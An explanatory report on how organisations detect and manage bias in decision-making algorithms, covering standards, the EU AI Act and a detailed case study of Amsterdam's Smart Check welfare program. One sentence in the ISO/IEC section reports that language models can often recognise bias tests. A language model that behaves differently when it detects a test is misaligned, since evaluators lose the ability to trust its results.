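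Schwartz and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much bias is too much. They say responsibility for managing bias should belong to a specific team or person, such as the chief model risk officer that many large consumer finance companies have. They also recommend two safeguards from banking. "Effective challenge" means that experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change the design. "Three lines of defence" means that separate teams develop the model, manage its risks and audit it.

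Some argue that an organisation should sometimes abandon a system instead of managing its bias. German journalists tested a hiring program that was supposed to judge personality from video, and found that candidates scored higher if they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. Giving men and women equal scores would not have made the program better at judging personality.

### Internal audits

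Audits are another way to check a developer's work. Schwartz and colleagues note that "audit" can mean anything from a bank's regular review of its models to general documentation, and that audits vary widely in quality.

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an influential framework for internal audits, in which a company's own auditors examine a system in five stages before launch. They decide what the audit should cover, map the people involved, collect the developers' documents, test the system, and compare the results with the ethical aims they started from. Each stage produces documents for a final report, and the company then decides whether to launch.

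Internal auditors can see code and data that outsiders usually cannot, but they depend on the company whose work they judge. Schwartz and colleagues raise a similar concern about impact assessments, in which an organisation predicts a system's effects on people. They warn that the teams being assessed may have too much influence over the result, and that an assessment made only once, at the start, soon goes out of date.

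### The ISO/IEC specification

The most detailed requirements are in ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). ISO and IEC are international bodies that publish voluntary technical standards. Their members voted on a final draft between June and September 2024, and ISO/IEC published the specification in October. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. These are the main steps in the final draft:

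| Stage | What the organisation does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Identifies the people the system may affect, assesses the risks of bias, and sets tolerances | Data sources, risks, and reasons for the tolerances |
| Design and development | Looks for bias in the input features and labels, and considers adjusting the data | Reasons for the choice of features |
| Verification and validation | Tests the data, the model and the whole system, comparing results between groups | A test plan and a report, including when to repeat the tests |
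| Operation | Checks that its measures against bias still work | Logs, and changes in how or where people use the system |
| Disposal | Keeps the documents and data it may need to investigate past bias | The retained files |

Most of these steps are requirements, but keeping files after disposal is only a recommendation.

The rules on tolerances require the organisation to decide how much residual bias is acceptable before it evaluates the system. It must state these tolerances as numbers, such as a maximum false positive rate, and justify them in writing. If the system works better for some groups than for others, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

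The organisation must also name the stakeholders involved in the decision, who must say whether they are satisfied. This resembles Curto and Comim's agreement, but the final draft does not specify what happens if a stakeholder is dissatisfied. An employer could record a trade union's objection and launch its hiring program anyway.

The final draft lists many techniques for reducing bias but gives little help in choosing between them. According to the list, raising a decision threshold tends to give more people a positive outcome. This is true for a lender that refuses anyone whose risk score is above the threshold, but a college that admits anyone whose score is above it would admit fewer people.

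For systems that generate text, ISO/IEC suggests standard tests and sets of prompts that differ only in the group a person belongs to. Vohra and Ravikiran found that language models can often recognise such tests, so a good result is less reassuring.

### The IEEE bias profile

IEEE (2024), a professional association of engineers, addresses similar issues in its standard 7003-2024. The standard includes criteria for choosing the data developers use to check for bias, and guidelines for stating where a system is and is not suitable. Such a statement might have discouraged Broward County from using the COMPAS scales on people awaiting trial. The standard also includes suggestions for preventing users from misinterpreting results, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause.

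The main record is a "bias profile". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it documents an organisation's decisions about identifying bias, assessing risks and reducing bias throughout the system's lifecycle. The organisation also identifies its stakeholders. It makes its own judgements in the profile, as it does under NIST's guidance.

The IEEE standard's working group aims to reduce harmful bias while making the best use of "productive bias", which guides a system towards useful results. For example, a hospital hiring for its intensive care unit might want a program to favour nurses with intensive care experience. Someone still has to judge which biases are productive. If fewer nurses from one group have had the chance to work in intensive care, favouring experience could be both useful and unfair.

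### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns many of these recommendations into law for "high-risk" systems. These include many of the systems that employers, lenders, schools and police use to make decisions about people, and AI in some products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, the company or authority that uses it.

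Under Article 10, a provider must examine its data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible.

Under Article 15, if a system keeps learning after it goes on the market, the provider must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. Suppose a hiring program learns from the candidates recruiters choose, and recruiters see only the candidates it ranks highest. If it wrongly ranks older applicants low, recruiters will choose few of them, and the program will learn from those choices to keep ranking them low. The provider could break this loop by also showing recruiters some randomly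 selected candidates.

The provider must keep technical documentation, including the measures it used to check for discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 9 also requires a risk management process throughout the system's lifecycle, and any residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

In practice the provider first judges what is acceptable. For most high-risk uses in areas such as hiring and lending, it also checks its own compliance before putting the system on the market. Its judgement may not stand, because public authorities can later demand the documents, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

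These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to an independent online guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

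The delay happened partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The ISO/IEC specification is not a substitute for them. Europe's standards bodies adopted it in December 2024 as CEN/CLC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), but a catalogue entry lists no EU law that it supports. A company that follows it may find compliance easier, but gets no legal presumption that its system meets the Act.

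### Using sensitive data to find bias

An organisation cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without some information about people's ethnicity. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit-scoring program that does not use gender. The developers can still keep a separate record of each person's gender to test whether the program treats men and women differently.

European privacy law makes this difficult for some groups. It prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age.

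The original AI Act created an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data when they need it to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a now extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. One reason was that tools outside the high-risk category, such as those that score applications for public permits, can also discriminate.

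The exception is narrow. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the European Commission proposed allowing the processing when "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament raised the standard to "strictly necessary". The organisation must use other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, if they would work as well. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

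Article 4a allows developers to use sensitive data to look for bias but does not require them to look. A provider of a high-risk system will have to do so under Article 10, but the developer of a lower-risk permit tool may choose not to. A cautious lawyer might advise against looking, since collecting sensitive data creates legal risks and finding a disparity could create more.

In the United States, some methods of reducing bias carry legal risk. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, or treating someone worse because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule harms one group disproportionately. A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each race to reduce disparate impact may be accused of disparate treatment. Rodolfa and colleagues used such cut-offs in their method for closing gaps between groups. According to Schwartz and colleagues, lenders and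 employers are more likely to change their models' inputs or settings. For testing, they often estimate people's race from their surnames and addresses.

### What written rules can achieve

Written rules make it harder to change the definition of success after seeing the results. Under the ISO/IEC specification, Northpointe would have had to set tolerances for COMPAS before testing it. ProPublica could still have objected to those tolerances, but Northpointe could not have chosen them to fit the test results.

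A good test plan also lets someone else repeat the tests. An auditor who knows which people a developer counted, and over what period, could find a mistake like the 998 extra defendants in ProPublica's file. A new team that retrains the program three years later can run the same tests and see whether a gap has grown.

A company can ignore NIST's guidance or leave a stakeholder process when it becomes inconvenient, but a provider that breaks the AI Act may have to pay a fine or withdraw its product. For high-risk systems, though, these penalties will mostly not apply until December 2027, and authorities will need enough staff and expertise to challenge what providers tell them.

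A company can keep careful records and still measure the wrong thing. A hiring program could pass every planned test because the test data came from prejudiced employers, as in Sariola and colleagues' study. Schwartz and colleagues and ISO/IEC warn about misleading measures of this kind, but a developer has to recognise the problem before planning a test for it.

### Who chooses the fairness criterion

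The main objection to this approach is that the rules require developers to measure bias but don't specify which fairness criterion to use. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria conflict, and argue that no single formula can define fairness. ISO/IEC requires "appropriate" measures and a written reason for choosing them. The AI Act does not name a criterion either.

To see how much this leaves open, suppose an employer uses a program to decide whom to interview. There are two groups of 400 applicants, and 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second would do the job well. The developer can choose between two versions, which have the same rates as the two tools in the earlier example about base rates:

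| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25% and 8.3% | 25% and 25% |
| False negative rate | 25% and 25% | 25% and 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% and 75% | 75% and 50% |
| Share invited to interview | 50% and 25% | 50% and 37.5% |

A developer that limits gaps in predictive value to 5 percentage points will accept the first version and reject the second, while one that applies the same limit to gaps in error rates will do the reverse. Both could set their limits in advance, give sensible reasons and keep perfect records, so an auditor who checked only whether they had followed the procedure would have to pass both.

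Discrimination law also limits the choice. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, both versions would count as evidence of adverse impact, because the second group's selection rate is 50% of the first group's in the first version and 75% in the second. The employer could still try to justify the difference as necessary for the job.

The four-fifths rule is a loose form of independence, so in this case the law does favour a criterion. But Schwartz and colleagues report that US federal appeals courts disagree about whether a disparity must be large enough to matter in practice, or only too large to attribute to chance. Under EU law, courts generally consider whether a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the organisation can justify it, without applying a fixed percentage.

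Comparing groups can also miss discrimination against individuals. Under US disability law, an employer may have to adapt a test for a particular applicant, even if disabled people as a group score well on it. The employer can't meet that duty by keeping differences between groups within a set limit.

Legislators could remove more of the developer's discretion by choosing one criterion for every system, but this could do more harm than good. In the rent example, a legal requirement of demographic parity would have caused 60 families to lose their homes. Regulators could more plausibly set criteria for one use at a time, such as hiring or pretrial release, after hearing from the people affected. Regulators would still have to make a moral choice, but voters and courts could hold them accountable for it more easily than they could a private developer.

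A more modest reform would separate what a developer must disclose from what it must achieve. In the interview example, a rule could require the developer to publish all four rows of the table, whichever limit it had chosen. Applicants and their representatives could then see which disparity the developer had accepted and argue that it chose wrongly. The ISO/IEC duty to explain differences between groups is a step towards such a rule.

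## Whether these development processes work in practice

These processes depend on someone measuring error rates for each group so that developers can publish them, and on stakeholders being able to state a fairness objective they can agree on. Researchers have asked developers how they deal with fairness, and have asked members of the public to write their own fairness criteria. In one well-documented case, the city of Amsterdam tried to follow most of the usual advice from start to finish. It spent about four years on a program for screening welfare applications, tested it for bias, corrected it, and abandoned it after a live trial in 2023.

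### How developers treat fairness

In *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 117 professionals about how important they consider fairness, how they handle it and what skills it requires. The respondents gave fairness less weight than other software qualities, such as accuracy and security, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude that developers still treat it as a "second-class quality aspect". Respondents also said the work requires an understanding of society as well as technical skill, which supports Curto and Comim's advice to build teams from several disciplines.

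Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with varied roles and levels of experience, across 23 countries. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy, but the practitioners could name many sources of unfairness, such as unrepresentative data and poor labels. Despite this knowledge, they reported cleaning, balancing or adding to their data only inconsistently, and they left gaps in the documentation. They often put the model's overall performance, a deadline or a missing feature ahead of fairness.

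A fairness requirement can also be too vague to act on. Boufaied and colleagues quote one that tells developers to treat loan applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider applicants' finances, and nobody could test a program against this sentence. A developer could test the objective in the earlier rent example, that migrants in need should get grants at the same rate as other tenants in need. Terminology can also be confusing. Boufaied and colleagues write that a system is highly unlikely to achieve both demographic parity and statistical parity, which are usually two names for the same criterion.

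Both studies rely on what people said about their own work. Volunteers for a study of fairness may care about it more than their colleagues do, in which case ordinary practice is worse than these results suggest. Twenty-six interviews can show which obstacles developers face, but not how common they are. To find out whether careful teams build fairer systems, researchers would have to test the systems as well as question the teams. The AI Act's duties to look for bias also did not yet apply when participants answered, and they may change developers' priorities.

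*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 computer-science studies, selected from 1,722 Scopus search results that mentioned both "software" and "fairness". Most of the studies propose methods and algorithms. The research concentrates on adjusting a model's outputs after training, so developers will find less help with the early stages of a project or the root causes of bias. Few of the studies involved companies, and the methods were generally not yet ready for everyday use.

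The search would have missed machine-learning papers that never use the word "software", and Nepomuceno and Petrillo left out studies that only evaluate existing tools. The gap they found still matters because Curto and Comim's method and NIST's guidance both begin with the decision whether to build a system at all, and a team facing that decision has less research to draw on than one that wants to adjust a cut-off. An earlier study by Holstein and others, which Boufaied and colleagues cite, found a related mismatch between researchers, who concentrated on correcting algorithms, and practitioners, who gave priority to collecting data and to auditing systems with little information about which groups people belong to.

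### What people ask for when they set the criteria

The stakeholder processes also depend on people outside the company, who may never have heard of a false positive rate. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people with no AI training to decide how to check a program for fairness, a job developers usually do. The program rates borrowers as good or bad credit risks, using a German data set with 20 facts about each of 1,000 people. Working individually with a researcher, each participant chose and ranked the facts the check should cover, picked a fairness criterion for each one, and set the largest gap they would accept.

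Only two of the 20 facts, age and gender, have legal protection, but the participants also wanted to check many others. They matched different criteria to different facts, whereas developers often apply a single criterion to every group they check. The participants' limits varied but were stricter than those experts typically use, such as the 10-point convention and the four-fifths rule. Some participants preferred to design their own criterion.

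A second study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 people without AI training the means to do that. Twelve of them had previously had a loan approved. A researcher first asked what fairness meant to them, then explained eight existing criteria as examples. Participants could use an interactive tool to adopt one of these, combine several, or write something new. If the tool could not express an idea, the researcher helped make it precise and wrote the code on the spot. The program then showed how it performed on the participant's criterion.

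One participant wanted to measure how many foreign workers the program rated as good among those who had paid late in the past but turned out to be good borrowers. This resembles a false negative rate, but for a much narrower group than the usual comparisons cover. Participants also wrote rules about how the program reaches its decisions. For example, the tool allowed them to require that gender have no influence, or that being a foreign worker count for less than credit history.

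Criteria of these two kinds can work against each other. Someone might ask the program to ignore gender and also to be equally accurate for men and women. As Hellman's housing example showed, a program may need to know which group people belong to in order to predict well for all of them, so ignoring gender could make equal accuracy harder to achieve.

Strict limits also require a lot of data. In the second study, the researchers kept 200 people's records, a fifth of the total, for testing. Suppose these people split evenly into two groups, and the program has a 70% chance of rating anyone in either group as good. Chance alone would still produce a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the groups about 40% of the time. Chance has a larger effect in narrower groups. If only ten people in the test data were foreign workers with late payments who repaid their loans, one changed prediction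 would move the result for that group by 10 points.

The two studies are good evidence that people without training can turn their ideas about fairness into something a developer can measure, as long as they get help. This help takes a manageable amount of a researcher's time. Sessions in the second study took about 95 minutes, so 20 stakeholders would need about 32 hours.

These studies are much weaker evidence that stakeholders can agree. Participants worked individually, so nobody had to give up a criterion to satisfy someone else, and their answers varied enough to suggest that a group would have disagreed about a lot. Nobody's own loan was at stake either. Participants in the second study had an average age of 31 and responded to public notices and a university's social media channels. People whom a bank had just refused might have asked for other things. When Amsterdam consulted representatives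 of its welfare recipients about a real system, they agreed that the city should not use it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of defrauding the childcare benefits system. The scandal involved an algorithm that drew up risk profiles, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Reporters from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents their analysis of the data.

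Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a program to choose which applications to investigate. It was meant to flag fewer applicants and to be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep applicants from going into debt by receiving money they would have to pay back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

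Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that would reveal them indirectly, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city assessed the program's effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, a data protection commission and the firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

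People would still make the decisions. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), describes three stages of review. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to pay. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the program too readily.

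The main weakness was in the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations and so covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the program could learn city staff's prejudices along with their expertise.

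### The city's choice of criterion

The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It therefore chose to equalise the false positive share. Unlike the false positive rate, this divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the program:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
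| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because flags were more likely to be wrong for them. The same pattern arose in the COMPAS dispute, also because the groups' base rates differed. Here, the figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigating, according to the city's labels.

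With base rates like these, equalising the false positive share would not have equalised the false positive rate. If the program had wrongly flagged 15% of everyone in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about a third more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch one. The two measures would be much closer among ordinary applicants, since nearly everyone in both groups is innocent.

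The city rejected the last measure on the grounds that it concerns the program's efficiency, not its harm to vulnerable groups. This is a sensible reason, and close to Buijsman's advice to start from the mistake that harms people most. But the choice also determined which disparities the city would count as a problem.

### The first tests and the correction

In May 2022, the city tried the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as people with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women.

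The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. So the program had not simply copied the caseworkers' habits.

To correct the program, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Each of the 40 Western cases that needed investigating gets a weight of 1.25, and each of the other 60 Western cases gets 0.83, so that each set counts as 50. The weights are reversed for the non-Western applicants. Half of each group now counts as needing investigation, so a fact that only reveals someone's nationality no longer helps the program predict who needs investigating. This removes the link between nationality and risk whether it came from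 prejudiced caseworkers or from a real difference in how often people make mistakes on the form.

In further tests, the corrected program had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch ones. It also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The program still wrongly flagged men more often, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The reporters later discovered the bias against parents, which the city had not checked for.

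The correction also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing this sort of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorems rule out meeting all the criteria exactly, but a program that made fewer mistakes could reduce several gaps at once.

### The live pilot

The city then used the corrected program on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, and the Algorithm Register entry to April to July. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The biases changed direction:

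| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected version, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected version, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The program also failed in its main purpose, because it increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The reporters' two accounts differ on how directly the program and caseworkers were compared. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the program, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the program replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

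The program failed partly because its scores were based on data in which more than half of the people needed investigating. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Suppose the true share was 50% in the training data and 7% among live applicants. The odds that an average applicant needs investigating then fall from 1 to 0.075. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 in the training data but only 0.096 among live applicants, so the city would have been sending investigators people who had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation.

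Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The live applicants differed from the people in the training data, and a correction that balances one set of people may overcorrect for another. Parikh and colleagues saw a similar failure in the laboratory when base rates changed.

Some of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the program wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A 22% higher share for women would mean 98 wrong flags, 18 more than for men. A program that treated men and women alike would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. If the program made more mistakes than this and the 22% difference held, the evidence of bias would be stronger.

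The results also depend on investigators' judgements. A flag counted as wrong if investigators decided the application had not needed a closer look. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags in that group would count as wrong, and the program would look more biased against Dutch applicants than it was.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the reporters, so officials ran the reporters' tests and returned only totals. The officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some of their new figures for the corrected program differed slightly from those in the city's report on bias. The conclusions stayed the same, but the city had trouble repeating its own tests even though it had kept unusually full records.

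### The welfare recipients' objections

The city had also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-person committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials first presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021, about two years after the design work began. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer facts and to leave out age. But after two more meetings, its members still opposed the project. In March 2022, they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and stopped taking part.

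One of their arguments was that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. The city could reply that the program also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. That makes the program more useful than if it looked only for fraud, but it does not answer the council's objection that everyone who asks for help would come under suspicion.

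The council also feared that the program would discriminate, and the first tests and the pilot both partly supported this fear. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told the reporters that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the burden of paperwork, officials' distrust of claimants, and benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living. This is close to Green's argument for looking beyond the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

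Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the system because he thought its members were too afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but then the consultation could only have changed the details. Curto and Comim's method would let stakeholders reject a system outright. Amsterdam's council did reject it, but the city went ahead anyway. This was consultation without a veto, so it cannot show how their method would have worked.

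One could argue that a committee of recipients should not have a veto, because other residents also pay for the welfare system and depend on it. Elected representatives could have weighed these interests, but city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The city's later descriptions leave much of this out. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* presents the Participation Council as an example of a citizen panel that gave "valuable input". It mentions that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked for this. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still contains the claims from before the pilot that the program treats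 groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. These claims would mislead someone who relied on the entry about how the program performed.

### Whether stopping was a success

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the program. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias". De Koning said the team could not rule out that the program was discriminating, although he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

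Whether the bias was enormous depends on the standard. The 22% gap between women and men is smaller than the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the first tests. If we borrow the four-fifths rule, it narrowly passes, since 1 divided by 1.22 is 0.82. Groot Wassink was making a political judgement about what residents of a city with this history would accept. The program also failed to reduce investigations, so it had little benefit to weigh against even a moderate disparity.

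Amsterdam's process looks most successful when compared with those of places that did less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud program disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Only an outside investigation revealed the bias in Rotterdam's program, which the city then suspended. Amsterdam found its program's faults within months, while using it on a limited number of applicants, and acted on them.

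De Zwart, by contrast, thinks the city used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. The council had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did. By the city's rough estimate, the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. Some applicants in the pilot also came under suspicion without cause, though for some of them the mistake may have ended at the first employee's check.

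Both sides are partly right, because some parts of the process worked much better than others. The impact assessments, expert reviews and tests on past data all wrongly indicated that the program was fair. Live monitoring then revealed the problem, and officials were willing to act on the results. On this evidence, careful procedures are better at detecting an unfair program than at producing a fair one.

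In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". But Amsterdam could have reduced the risk to applicants by scoring new applications without showing anyone the scores. Caseworkers would have carried on as usual, and experts could have re-examined the program's choices later, as they did in the first tests. This would probably have revealed that the program flagged too many people, and perhaps also that the biases had reversed.

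One case is not enough to estimate how often careful processes fail. Smart Check had particular weaknesses that another team might avoid, including training data on people already under investigation and a cut-off that did not suit ordinary applicants. But the case does show that following the recommended steps does not guarantee a fair system. Better evidence for the processes would be a system whose developers found a disparity through monitoring, reduced it, and kept it low in everyday use. De Koning's extra year might have provided such a case, or might have shown that each correction created a new problem.

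### Returning to caseworkers

The unfairness continued after the decision to stop, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why AI systems are held to a higher standard than people, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. One answer is that a program can apply the same mistake to every applicant in the city, while caseworkers' mistakes vary. But this does not excuse leaving a known disparity uncorrected, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

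Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* is a letter answering a city council motion that appears to date from 2024. It states that the city cannot prevent bias in handling applications, because every human being has it. Curto and Comim make nearly the same argument. The letter describes several ways to limit the effects, such as having a second person check every decision and not asking applicants about their religion or origin.

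Complaints would be a poor way to tell whether these measures work. The department that handles welfare received 301 complaints in three years about how staff treated people, but the city does not sort them by type. Since 2020, it has recorded only four with the word "discrimination" in the subject description. Applicants rarely know how staff treated anyone else, so someone investigated because of a caseworker's prejudice may have no reason to suspect it.

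A more promising plan in the letter is to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. If caseworkers investigate only the people they suspect, the city never learns how many of the others made mistakes, and it cannot tell whether groups really differ or staff just look more closely at some of them. Random checks can reveal both because they cover everyone at the same rate. They impose a small burden on people who have done nothing suspicious, but they spread it evenly. They would also have given Smart Check's developers the data they most needed, on applicants whom nobody had yet suspected.
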